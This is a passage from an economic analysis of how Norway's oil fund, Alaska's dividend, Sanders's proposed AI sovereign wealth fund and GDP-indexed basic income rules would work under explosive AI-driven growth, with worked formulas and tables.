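If the boom reaches both Norway and the fund, the rule works about as well as it does today. In the third scenario, the permitted withdrawal is larger than the mainland's entire output. Norwegians could spend that money on imported goods and AI services, but not on many more Norwegian nurses or builders, because the country's workforce is limited. The government would have to leave most of the withdrawal unspent or accept steep rises in wages and prices.

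The last scenario is possible because the fund owns only part of the world's capital, including on average about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. If most of the profits from AI went to firms that stayed unlisted, or to new firms that displaced the old ones, the fund could miss much of the boom. The withdrawal would roughly keep its purchasing power but would matter very little to a state in such a large economy.

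A higher expected return would also call the 3 percent into question. If the ministry concluded that the fund would earn 30 percent a year after inflation, the principle of spending the real return would permit a withdrawal of 6,377 billion kroner on the 2026 figures, or 139 percent of mainland GDP. Even a small error is now expensive, because each percentage point of the fund equals 4.6 percent of mainland GDP. The ministry cannot determine the right figure with its model, which relies on data from 1984 to 2021. Tölö and colleagues write that the model is not suited to capturing structural changes in the economy or financial markets.

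Interest rates add a further complication, because they would probably rise if people expected to be much richer soon and wanted to borrow against that income. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise. In the ministry's model the percentage loss is

D × increase in the interest rate

where D, the duration, is roughly the number of years until the bonds pay out. With a duration of 7, a rise of 3 percentage points would cost 21 percent of the bonds' value. The model assumes that bonds make up 30 percent of the fund, so the fund would lose about 6 percent. Shares would also fall unless investors expected profits to grow enough to make up for the higher rates. The expected return could therefore go up just as the fund lost value, and a ministry that raised the percentage at once would be withdrawing more from a smaller fund.

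Share prices can also rise faster than the economy. If expectations of an AI boom doubled the fund's value, 3 percent of it would be twice as much money before any extra output existed. A cash-flow rule would delay spending until companies paid out their profits. But companies often reinvest their earnings in a boom, so this rule could keep spending low for years after the gains had become real. Moving gradually toward 3 percent of a several-year average of the fund's value would be a compromise. At 30 percent growth, a three-year average that includes the present year is about 21 percent below the current value, a modest reduction in exchange for protection against a bubble.

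### Saving for richer descendants

Norway's rule treats generations alike by giving each the same real income from the fund. If the next generation were 14 times richer, as it would be after ten years of 30 percent growth, equal payments would amount to a transfer from a poorer generation to a richer one. An extra krone means less to someone who already has a lot, and economists often assume that its value is inversely proportional to consumption raised to a power θ. With θ at 1, doubling consumption halves that value, and with θ at 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.

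Saving a krone for t years is then better than spending it now if

(1 + r)^t > (c(t)/c(0))^θ

where r is the real return and c is consumption per person. The formula gives the welfare of later people the same weight as that of people today. The table shows the value of a krone saved for ten years, compared with 1 for a krone spent immediately.

| What happens over ten years | Return | Value if θ = 1 | Value if θ = 2 |
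|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows 2% a year | 3% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Consumption grows 30% a year | 3% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Consumption grows 30% a year | 35% | 1.46 | 0.11 |
| Consumption halves | 3% | 2.69 | 5.38 |

With a return of 3 percent, saving for people who are sure to be 14 times richer makes no sense whether θ is 1 or 2. With a return of 35 percent, saving makes sense if θ is 1 but not if it is 2. High returns alone therefore don't determine whether to save, because the choice also depends on how much less an extra krone is worth to the rich, which economists disagree about.

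Uncertainty strengthens the case for saving. Suppose the only outcomes are an explosive boom and a halving of consumption, with a return of 3 percent in both. Saving is worthwhile if the chance of the bad outcome exceeds about 35 percent when θ is 1, or 18 percent when θ is 2. If people care more about the difference between rich and poor (a higher θ), they should save less when a boom is certain but more as insurance when it might not happen.

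Average consumption could also rise while many people lost their wages. Norwegians who owned little besides their ability to work would then need the fund most during the boom. Global shares are useful for this because they would probably do well if machines replaced workers. A state could save for this purpose even if it expected its citizens to be richer on average, as long as it later gave the money to those who had lost income.

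The case for spending early also depends on what the money would buy. Guyana can argue for it because the country still lacks basic roads and hospitals. Norway's advisory panel estimates that only a fifth of the projects in the national transport plan for 2025 to 2036 would bring benefits greater than their costs. Even if future Norwegians were certain to be much richer, the present generation would gain more from lower taxes than from building the other four fifths now.

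## Alaska's dividend and the proposed American AI wealth fund

Like Norway, Alaska invests part of its oil revenue, but since 1982 it has also paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders cites this dividend as a precedent for a national fund that would own half of the largest American AI companies. Payments from such funds follow earnings or share prices, which can grow much faster or slower than GDP.

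### How Alaska calculated the dividend

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties and other mineral revenue. The state may invest this principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The framers wanted to save for the future and to keep politicians from wasting the oil money that was about to arrive, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017).

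The legislature may spend the fund's earnings. In 1980 it decided to share some of them out, with larger dividends for people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated equal protection. The first dividends, in 1982, were therefore a flat 1,000 dollars each. The formula that lawmakers then used for over three decades was

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (net income of the last five years) / (number of eligible residents)

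Since 21 percent of a five-year total is 105 percent of an average year's income, and the formula pays out half of that, the payout is slightly more than half of an average year's income. Under the law reproduced in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), this income includes profits on assets the fund has sold but not gains on assets it still holds. The formula does not depend on oil revenue or on what the state needs for schools and roads.

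### The veto of 2016

In 2016 the legislature approved 1,362 million dollars for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that, and each resident received 1,022 dollars. One current and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without a new vote each year.

The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, so that the legislature and the governor keep control of spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempted money going into the fund but not money coming out. Regardless of the formula, dividends therefore need a yearly appropriation, which the governor can veto.

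Politicians have set the amount ever since. In 2017 the formula would have paid a record of about 2,350 dollars, but the legislature cut the dividend to roughly half that (Alaska Public Media, 2017). Lawmakers widely consider the formula unaffordable (Fortune, 2025).

The gap has since grown. In 2026 residents received 1,200 dollars, including 200 dollars of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The formula would have paid an estimated 3,800 dollars or so (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget*). The basic dividend of 1,000 dollars matched that of 2025, which was then the lowest ever after inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

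Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a formula dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it each time, according to the Juneau Independent. Even in 2026, when war in Iran had raised oil prices and state revenue, paying that dividend would have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from the state's main savings account. The majority preferred to spend most of the unexpected revenue on schools, infrastructure and other programs. Will Stapp, a Republican in the minority, complained that the state was "absolutely swimming in money" and still would not give people larger dividends.

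### A limit on withdrawals

In 2018 the legislature limited how much the state may withdraw from the fund each year for all purposes, including dividends. The limit was initially 5.25 percent of the fund's average market value over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years, and is now 5 percent. These withdrawals provide more than 55 percent of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. They rose from 2.7 billion dollars in fiscal year 2019 to 3.8 billion in 2026.

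The withdrawal for fiscal year 2027 is $4.0 billion. A formula dividend would have cost $2.47 billion, or 62 percent of the withdrawal. The basic dividend takes about 16 percent, if about 650,000 people receive it. The 2018 law protects the fund from overspending, but it leaves the split between dividends and public services to a political fight every year.

The long average would also make payments lag behind the fund's growth in a boom. The 4.0 billion dollars is 4.4 percent of the fund's June 2026 value of 91.9 billion dollars. If the fund grew by 30 percent a year, the same rule would release only 2.4 percent of its value at the time. Legislators have considered a 2026 bill that would reduce the 5 percent to 4.5 percent in small steps (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026).

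### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A company with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to the AI part.

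The bill requires the Treasury to adjust the computing threshold every year as training methods improve, but it does not index the $200 million. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, that sum would be as small relative to GDP as $14.5 million is today, and a tax meant for a few very large companies would reach many modest firms.

Companies would pay with new shares instead of money. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government's fund, which would then own half the company. A shareholder who had owned 10 percent would now own 5 percent.

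Whenever the company later issued shares, to raise money or to pay employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number, even though Sanders's office describes the tax as one-time. Suppose a company worth 100 billion dollars, half owned by the fund, sells shares to raise 10 billion for a data center worth exactly what it costs. The company is now worth 110 billion, and the fund's half is worth 55 billion, although the fund paid nothing. The new investors need 10 billion of the other 55 billion to match what they paid, which leaves the original private owners with 45 billion instead of 50. The original owners break even only if the data center is worth twice its cost. Companies could avoid this loss by paying for projects out of profits or with loans, because the fund would then bear half the cost.

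A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Members could not own shares in AI companies. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors they appointed could put these goals ahead of a company's profits. The fund's two purposes could then conflict. If the commission delayed a dangerous model and share prices fell, everyone's payment would fall too, so voters might come to oppose caution.

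### Five percent a year

The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus administrative costs. The average uses only that year's month-end values. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion at current valuations (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Five percent of that is $350 billion, which is about $1,000 a person for a population of about 345 million, or 1.1 percent of a GDP of a little over $32 trillion.

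The arithmetic is correct, but spending the whole payout on checks would leave nothing for health care, education or housing, which the bill also names. The fund may also receive too little to make that payout. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends that companies pay their shareholders. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that he also acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out 700 billion dollars in total for it to receive 350 billion.

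The bill also would not guarantee anyone a payment. It says the 5 percent is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Alaska's dividend depends on the same kind of vote, and in 2026 the basic dividend was about a quarter of what the formula called for.

The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and neither chamber has passed it. Roll Call called it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. The general idea has wider support. President Trump has said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and in 2025 he ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund, though the order did not mention AI.

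### Objections to the bill

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the government also buys from these companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. The bill partly addresses this problem by giving the shareholder votes to a commission whose members the president can remove only for misconduct or neglect. But Congress would still write the rules for AI companies and decide how to spend the payout, so it would have a reason to keep the companies' share prices high.

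DeHaven also points out that Alaska and Norway saved revenue from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas this fund would take shares from private owners. The bill's rationale is that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations. That is a serious argument for giving the public some share, but it does not justify a share of half. It also applies poorly to makers of chips and robots, and people outside the United States wrote much of the material.

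Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the state would have an incentive never to let these companies fail. The bill bans bailouts with the fund's own money, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money. Sanders says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would lose no investment, but people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

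The American Action Forum expects government directors to slow innovation. Sanders would partly agree, since one purpose of the bill is to let the public slow AI down. Other critics told The Center Square that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if it kept its management and significant business in the United States. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new country, and its rules would not stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere.

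### When share prices and GDP diverge

As with Norway's fund, the payout would fall behind if GDP grew faster than the fund, and competition could cause that. Suppose a company performs 1 billion tasks a year with AI, charging 10 dollars for each and spending 1 dollar on each, so its profit is 9 billion dollars. Rivals then develop equally good models and force the price down to 1.10 dollars. Customers now buy 20 billion tasks a year, but the profit on them is only 2 billion dollars because the gains went to customers through the lower price.

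If no rival can match the company's model, the company can keep its price high and sell more as demand grows. Its profits might then rise faster than GDP, especially if other businesses replaced workers with the model and paid the company part of what they had spent on wages.

The table illustrates how the proposed fund would fare in these cases. GDP starts at 32 trillion dollars and grows by 30 percent a year for ten years, to 441 trillion. Prices and population stay constant, and the growth rates of the companies' value are net of dividends.

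| Yearly growth in AI companies' value | Fund after ten years | Payout per person | Payout as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because competition holds down profits | $7 trillion | $1,000 | 0.08% |
| 30%, in step with GDP | $97 trillion | $14,000 | 1.1% |
| 40%, because profits concentrate | $202 trillion | $29,000 | 2.3% |

A payment fixed at 1.1 percent of GDP would be 14,000 dollars in all three cases, if the government could raise the taxes to pay for it. The share peg generates its own revenue and pays more than this when profits concentrate, which is also when workers are most likely to need help. But it pays far less when companies compete. Most people might not mind, since cheap AI would let their incomes buy more, but falling prices do little for someone who has lost a job and has hardly any income.

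Gains could also go to owners whom the bill does not tax, such as landlords, power companies and banks that use AI. But the fund would take half of each new AI company once that company passed the revenue threshold. Norway's fund, which buys its shares on the market, has no such claim on new companies.

As in Norway, a stock market bubble could raise the payout before output rose. The bill's one-year average would give little protection against this, and Alaska's five-year average would give more.

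### The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's fund

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would peg payments to profits instead of share prices. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became very large relative to world output. Companies might agree to this before they know which of them will earn such profits, because signing costs little while the profits are unlikely.

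Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owes half of any profit above 1 percent of world output. World output is 100 trillion dollars and the company makes a profit of 0.8 trillion, so it owes nothing. If both grow tenfold, it still owes nothing, because its profit is 8 trillion and the threshold has risen from 1 trillion to 10 trillion. If its profit instead reaches 50 trillion, or 5 percent of world output, it owes 20 trillion, which is half of the 40 trillion above the threshold.

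This clause would therefore apply only when profits are concentrated, however much the economy grows. Ten firms that each earned 0.8 percent of world output would together earn 8 percent and owe nothing, while Sanders's fund would own half of each one it could tax. An advantage is that a stock market bubble cannot trigger the clause, since it depends on profits that companies have actually made. But a company could try to hide profits or move them to a firm that had not signed.

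OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" in its 2026 plan, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. Sanders cites the plan to support the bill but told reporters that the public also needs the power to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. A country could separate the two aims by giving citizens shares without votes and leaving safety to regulators. If such a fund also owned companies that use AI, it would lose less when competition among AI suppliers reduced their profits.

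Korinek and Lockwood favor public ownership stakes as insurance. If AI disappoints, a fund earns modest returns, but if AI transforms the economy, the fund's returns probably rise just as wage tax revenue falls. They have in mind governments buying shares with tax revenue, which need not discourage investment. A surprise levy on existing wealth would not discourage it either, because nobody can undo past investments, but they consider such a levy impractical because investors could see it as expropriation and fear another. Sanders's bill would confirm that fear, because it taxes later share issues and every new company that grows large enough.

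### Taxes when wages and then consumption shrink

Korinek and Lockwood expect that governments may have to change their main tax twice. In the first stage, machines replace most labor but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The most that a tax on wages can then raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labor earns 60 percent of income, and 9.5 percent when labor earns 10 percent.

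They recommend taxing consumption instead. A permanent consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as taking 20 percent of all wages and existing wealth, because it takes a fifth of whatever people spend. Owners of AI companies pay it when they spend their profits. If the rate stays constant, the tax gives people no reason to spend now rather than save.

By their rough calculation, the United States would need a 37.5 percent tax on consumption to raise all its present tax revenue, since taxes are about a quarter of GDP and consumption about two thirds. The rate would have to be higher if a boom put more of the economy into data centers and factories. If consumption fell to 40 percent of GDP, raising the same share of GDP would take a rate of 62.5 percent. Evasion and people doing more for themselves at home would limit how high a government could set the rate.

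Governments could then add a tax on income from capital, although it would discourage some investment. Taxes on rents, meaning profits beyond what makes an investment worthwhile, would avoid this problem. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopoly power can all yield rents, but tax officials struggle to distinguish them from a fair reward for risk. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them, for instance per unit of text generated. They advise against relying on taxes on computers or robots at this stage, because businesses would invest less.

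In the second stage, AI systems or a few very rich owners reinvest most of what the economy produces, and little of it ever becomes human consumption. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree from which a government takes a harvest every year. In their simplest model the best yearly tax is

1 − β

where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. With β at 0.96, the government takes 4 percent of the capital each year. If the capital would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year, it still grows by 24.8 percent, and so does the revenue.

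This tax works much like the payout rule of a wealth fund, and its 4 percent rate lies between Norway's 3 percent and Alaska's 5. The best rate depends on how willing people are to wait. If they care more about keeping consumption even from year to year, and AI capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, because they would rather have some of the future growth now. The model assumes that a government can collect the tax from whoever controls nearly all the capital. Without a fund or a tax already in place, the government might no longer be able to.

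## A basic income set as a share of GDP

A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Alaska's dividend depends on a fund, but lawmakers can tie a tax-funded basic income to any index they choose. The main choice is between an amount fixed in purchasing power and a fixed share of GDP. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest calling the fixed share a "universal high income" if GDP explodes. No country has a permanent basic income, according to Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, so comparisons of the two options rest on estimates and models.

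### The falling cost of a poverty-line income

A basic income at the poverty line would have cost the United States 9.35 percent of GDP in 1967 and 2.67 percent in 2024. In both years, the payment is $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, in 2024 dollars. These figures come from a study summarized in *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967-2024* (2026) by BIEN, an international network of basic income researchers and supporters.

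These are net costs. Paying everyone in 2024 would have taken $4.86 trillion, or 16.6 percent of GDP. But the calculation also includes a 50 percent tax on all other income, which stops once a household has paid back its whole basic income. Until then, the household's net benefit is

U − 0.5 × Y

where U is its basic income and Y its other income. For example, a parent with one child receives $24,000. With no other income, the parent keeps all of it. With earnings of $24,000, the tax takes back half, and with earnings of $48,000 it takes back everything. The net benefits of all households add up to $783.7 billion, which taxpayers with higher incomes would have to cover unless the government cut other spending.

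The estimate leaves out any effect on how much people work, which could matter because the new tax comes on top of existing ones. A family of four nearing the point where its net benefit ends would keep only about 30 cents of each extra dollar earned.

The real cost hardly changed between 1967 and 2024, going from $756 billion to $784 billion in 2024 dollars, while GDP grew 3.6-fold. The population also grew, but incomes rose, so the average recipient household needed less. A larger payment costs disproportionately more, since more households gain from it and each pays back a smaller share. At $24,000 per adult and $12,000 per child, the net cost in 2024 would have been 6.59 percent of GDP.

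AI could reverse part of this decline if it eliminated jobs, because people without wages would pay back less of their basic income. If nobody paid any of it back, the net cost would be the full $4.86 trillion. In an economy ten times as large with the same population, that would still be only 1.7 percent of GDP.

### What an 11 percent share would require

A basic income set as a share of GDP grows as fast as the economy, so the revenue that funds it must keep pace. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to be for the government's share of AI income to cover such a payment. The paper's benchmark is a payment of 11 percent of GDP, or $12,000 a year for every American adult.

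In the model, machines do 42 percent of all tasks and people do the rest. AI makes the machines γ times as productive as before. The smallest γ that pays for the transfer is

γ* = (b / (Θ × (1 − c) × R))^σ

where b is the transfer as a share of GDP, Θ is the share of the machine owners' income that the state captures, and c is the share lost to running costs and compliance. R is what the owners of these machines earn before AI improves them, as a share of GDP:

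R = a^(1/σ) × (A × k)^(1 − 1/σ)

Here, a is the share of tasks that machines do, A is general productivity, and k is the ratio of capital to output. The parameter σ, set at 0.66, measures how easily one task can replace another. With Nayebi's figures for the United States, R is about 14 percent.

The table shows the results for two transfers and two rates of capture. The lower rate, 14.5 percent, is the effective federal tax rate on American corporations. Costs take 60 percent. The last column follows from the formula but is not in Nayebi's paper.

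| Transfer | State captures | Required productivity of AI | Implied income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times today's | 190% of GDP |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% of GDP |

The first result is impossible because the machine owners cannot earn more than the whole of GDP. At a capture rate of 14.5 percent and costs of 60 percent, the state receives 5.8 percent of the owners' income, so it could never raise 11 percent of GDP from this source, however good AI became. To raise that much with the same costs, it would have to capture at least 27.5 percent. The other three cases are possible, though two require the owners to earn more than four fifths of all income.

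The results also depend on Nayebi's unusual assumption that better AI makes the automated tasks more important to the economy, so that their share of income rises. In models with weak links, such as that of Jones and Tonetti, very productive machines make their tasks cheap, and those tasks earn a shrinking share of income. Under this more usual assumption, better AI would make the transfer harder to fund from machine income.

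In other respects the test is strict, because it assumes that no new kinds of work appear and counts none of the government's existing revenue. Nayebi presents it as a stress test of institutions rather than a forecast. Nayebi concludes that raising public capture from a low to a moderate level helps more than going from there to full nationalization, and that competition among AI companies can make the transfer harder to fund because it reduces the profits that governments can tax.

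### After tenfold growth

Eleven percent of American GDP, divided equally among all adults and children, is about $10,000 a person. The next table shows how this payment changes if GDP rises tenfold while prices and population stay constant.

| | Now | Fixed amount after tenfold growth | Fixed share after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per person | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 11% | 1.1% | 11% |

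A transfer of 1.1 percent of GDP is easy to fund. By Nayebi's formula, with everything else unchanged, AI would need to be only 1.2 times as productive as today's machines at the present rate of capture, and today's machines would be enough if that rate rose to one-third.

How much workers would need depends on their wages. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a blog post from September 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how far the labor share can fall before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. Suppose that without AI, the economy grows 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of income. If AI raises growth to g, the lowest labor share after ten years that leaves workers no worse off is

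60 × (1.02/(1 + g))^10 percent

This formula gives 45 percent if growth is 5 percent a year, 28 percent if it is 10 percent, 18 percent if it is 15 percent, and about 5 percent if it is 30 percent. Growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario that Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute.

Slow growth can therefore be harder on workers than fast growth. In one of Tabarrok's scenarios, AI raises growth only from 2 to 2.1 percent while the labor share falls to 56.6 percent, and compensating workers would take 2.7 percent of GDP. In another, AI displaces three quarters of labor income but growth reaches 10 percent, and compensation would take 5.3 percent of GDP.

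After ten years of 30 percent growth, about 5 percent of GDP would replace everything workers would have earned without AI, even if wages had disappeared completely. A basic income of 11 percent of GDP would pay them roughly twice that amount. If wages disappeared sooner, replacing them would take a larger share of GDP, 47 percent in the first year of the boom and 18 percent in the fifth. The calculation treats workers as one group, although some could lose their jobs while others got large raises.

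Tabarrok's benchmark is a level of income. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares this kind of target with a fixed ratio between the incomes of workers who gain from AI and workers it replaces. If the target is to keep replaced workers at their old income, the tax on the winners must rise at first. It can fall later because the compensation can never exceed the replaced workers' old income, while the winners' wages keep growing. Under a fixed ratio, the tax must keep rising as AI spreads and the gap in market wages widens.

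Fast growth also makes wasteful programs tolerable. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises output tenfold but leaves ordinary households with a much smaller share. AI agents wrote most of the paper from an outline by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose total consumption is 100, of which ordinary households get 70. After the leap it is 1,000, of which they get 35 and the owners of AI get 965. The government taxes the owners at 30 percent and wastes 27 percent of the revenue. Households still receive 211, for a total of 246, which is 3.5 times what they had before.

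If the leap raises output by only half and households' consumption falls by a quarter, the same tax with the same waste leaves them about 6 percent better off than before. In the tenfold case, a tax of less than 4 percent would restore households' old consumption. Chen's model assumes that the tax does not reduce output, which is a serious weakness for a 30 percent tax but matters less for a 4 percent tax.

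### The case for a fixed amount

A basic income meant to give everyone enough to live on can stop growing once it does so. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel's essay predicting extreme inequality, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that what people can consume matters more than how they compare with others. A person with a thousand times today's wealth and no fear of aging has little reason to mind that someone else owns a galaxy. In a world that rich, a very small tax would give everyone a comfortable life.

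Extra money matters less the more a person already has. Raising a basic income from $90,000 to $100,000 therefore does little for recipients, but the same $10,000 matters even less to a taxpayer with an income of $10 million. This favors the larger payment unless the tax does other harm.

Funding a basic income set as a share of GDP could slow growth. Today, growth in rich countries comes mainly from better technology. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that in a fully automated economy, it would come mainly from owners reinvesting their income in more machines. Taxing that income would then slow growth as well as reduce the amount of capital.

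To illustrate how large the loss could be, suppose that all output belongs to owners who reinvest everything left after taxes, that output would grow 30 percent a year without taxes, and that recipients spend their whole basic income. Both versions of the payment start at 11 percent of GDP.

| After ten years | Fixed amount | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the start | 12.4 times | 10.7 times |
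| Payment per person | $10,000 | $107,000 |

Setting the basic income as a share of GDP makes the economy 14 percent smaller than it would be with a fixed payment, but recipients get more than ten times as much. People who live on a fixed payment gain nothing from the extra growth unless they own capital or the government later raises the payment. In this example, a share below 11 percent would eventually pay more than an 11 percent share, but only after several decades.

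Taxes could also drive capital abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who starts with equal holdings in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. They calculate that if capital earns 100 percent a year, the investor will have twice as much capital in the lower-tax country as in the other within a year. At a return of 5 percent, this takes around a decade. A country that wanted to pay out a large share of GDP might therefore need agreements with other countries, while a small fixed amount would require much less cooperation.

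Taxes that avoid both problems could fund a fixed payment. Nobody can move land to another country or produce less of it because of a tax. Land and other natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, so taxing them could not fund a basic income of 11 percent of GDP. But if they kept roughly that share, the tax could cover a fixed payment, which would cost 1.1 percent of GDP after tenfold growth.

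### The case for a share

The cost of necessities can rise during a boom, because factories can make more clothes and computers but cannot add land in the center of a city. Suppose land rents rise tenfold while all other prices stay the same, and that land accounts for 5 percent of average spending but 30 percent of a poor tenant's. The consumer price index rises by 45 percent, so a price-indexed payment goes from $10,000 to $14,500, but a tenant who had been living on that payment would need $37,000 to keep the same home and buy the same goods.

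This danger may be smaller for ordinary housing. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the most beautiful beaches but ignore family homes around Kansas City. People who no longer had to live near a job could also move somewhere cheaper. A share of GDP would keep recipients from falling further behind other bidders for scarce goods, but it would not give everyone a beach house. Human services raise a similar problem, since nurses' wages could rise much faster than a price-indexed payment.

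Poverty is also partly relative. The official American poverty line rises only with prices, while European measures usually follow the median income. After tenfold growth, a payment of $10,000 would be about 1 percent of GDP per person. People living on it might be unable to afford things that everyone around them considered normal, even if they had enough food. But a measure based on the median could miss this gap. If most people lived on the basic income alone, it would be the median income, and nobody would count as poor no matter how rich the owners of capital became.

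Another argument for setting a basic income as a share of GDP is that great inequality of wealth brings inequality of power. Trammell and Patel explain why full automation could make inequality grow without limit. Today, extra machines are worth less and less unless there are workers to use them, so when the rich save more, the return on capital falls and wages rise. Once machines can replace workers completely, they stay useful however many there are, and this correction disappears. If the rich then save more of their income than others and earn higher returns, for instance because only they can invest in private companies, their share of wealth keeps growing.

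Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* considers what it would take for capital to receive all income. Unless machines can replace people in every task, the return on capital must stay above depreciation plus the return savers demand, no matter how much capital there is. If the return fell below that level, people would stop adding capital and workers would keep part of the income.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could settle at around 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

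A basic income of 11 percent of GDP would reduce that inequality only slightly. If a government takes a share u of everyone's income and divides it equally, the Gini coefficient falls from G to (1 − u) × G. A share of 11 percent would lower it from 0.95 to 0.85, and the 1.1 percent that a fixed amount would cost after tenfold growth would lower it to 0.94. A government would need to take about 34 percent to reach even South Africa's level. The argument from power therefore supports a much larger share than 11 percent, or a change in who owns the capital.

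Trammell and Patel favor heavy, progressive taxes on capital and especially on large inheritances. They argue that under full automation, income would have almost nothing to do with merit, because it would depend mainly on who had owned capital at the start. On this view, a fixed basic income is unjust even if it meets every need, because most people would have no claim to the gains of a boom they had done as much to earn as anyone else.

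Mowshowitz does not think inequality is unjust in itself, but accepts "sufficient wealth soon becomes power" as a good counterargument. Mowshowitz also doubts the scenario because it assumes that people would keep control of AI systems and that property rights would survive. If AI systems owned most of the capital, or a small group controlled the state, a law promising everyone a share of GDP would be worth no more than one promising a fixed amount.

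Trammell and Ho discuss a milder version of this worry, which is that a basic income gives people money but almost no control over the machines that produce it, so they depend on a state that no longer needs their work. Owning shares directly would give them votes in companies and dividends wherever those companies moved. But every developed country already makes large payments to older and disabled people whose work employers do not value highly, so such payments can last even when the recipients lack economic leverage.

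Still, Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for an index that makes the basic income grow more slowly than output. The owners would have little need to lobby against a payment fixed in dollars, because economic growth would soon make it irrelevant.

### Intermediate rules

Besides paying a fixed amount or a fixed share of GDP, a government could guarantee a floor and add a smaller share of GDP, or let the payment grow with the square root of GDP. The table compares these rules for a payment that starts at $10,000, or 11 percent of GDP, with costs as a percentage of GDP in parentheses. The rule with a floor guarantees $8,000 and adds 2.2 percent of GDP, which is $2,000 at the start.

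| Rule | GDP falls by 20% | GDP rises tenfold | GDP rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | $10,000 (13.8%) | $10,000 (1.1%) | $10,000 (0.1%) |
| Floor plus smaller share | $9,600 (13.2%) | $28,000 (3.1%) | $208,000 (2.3%) |
| Square root of GDP | $8,900 (12.3%) | $31,600 (3.5%) | $100,000 (1.1%) |
| Fixed share | $8,000 (11%) | $100,000 (11%) | $1,000,000 (11%) |

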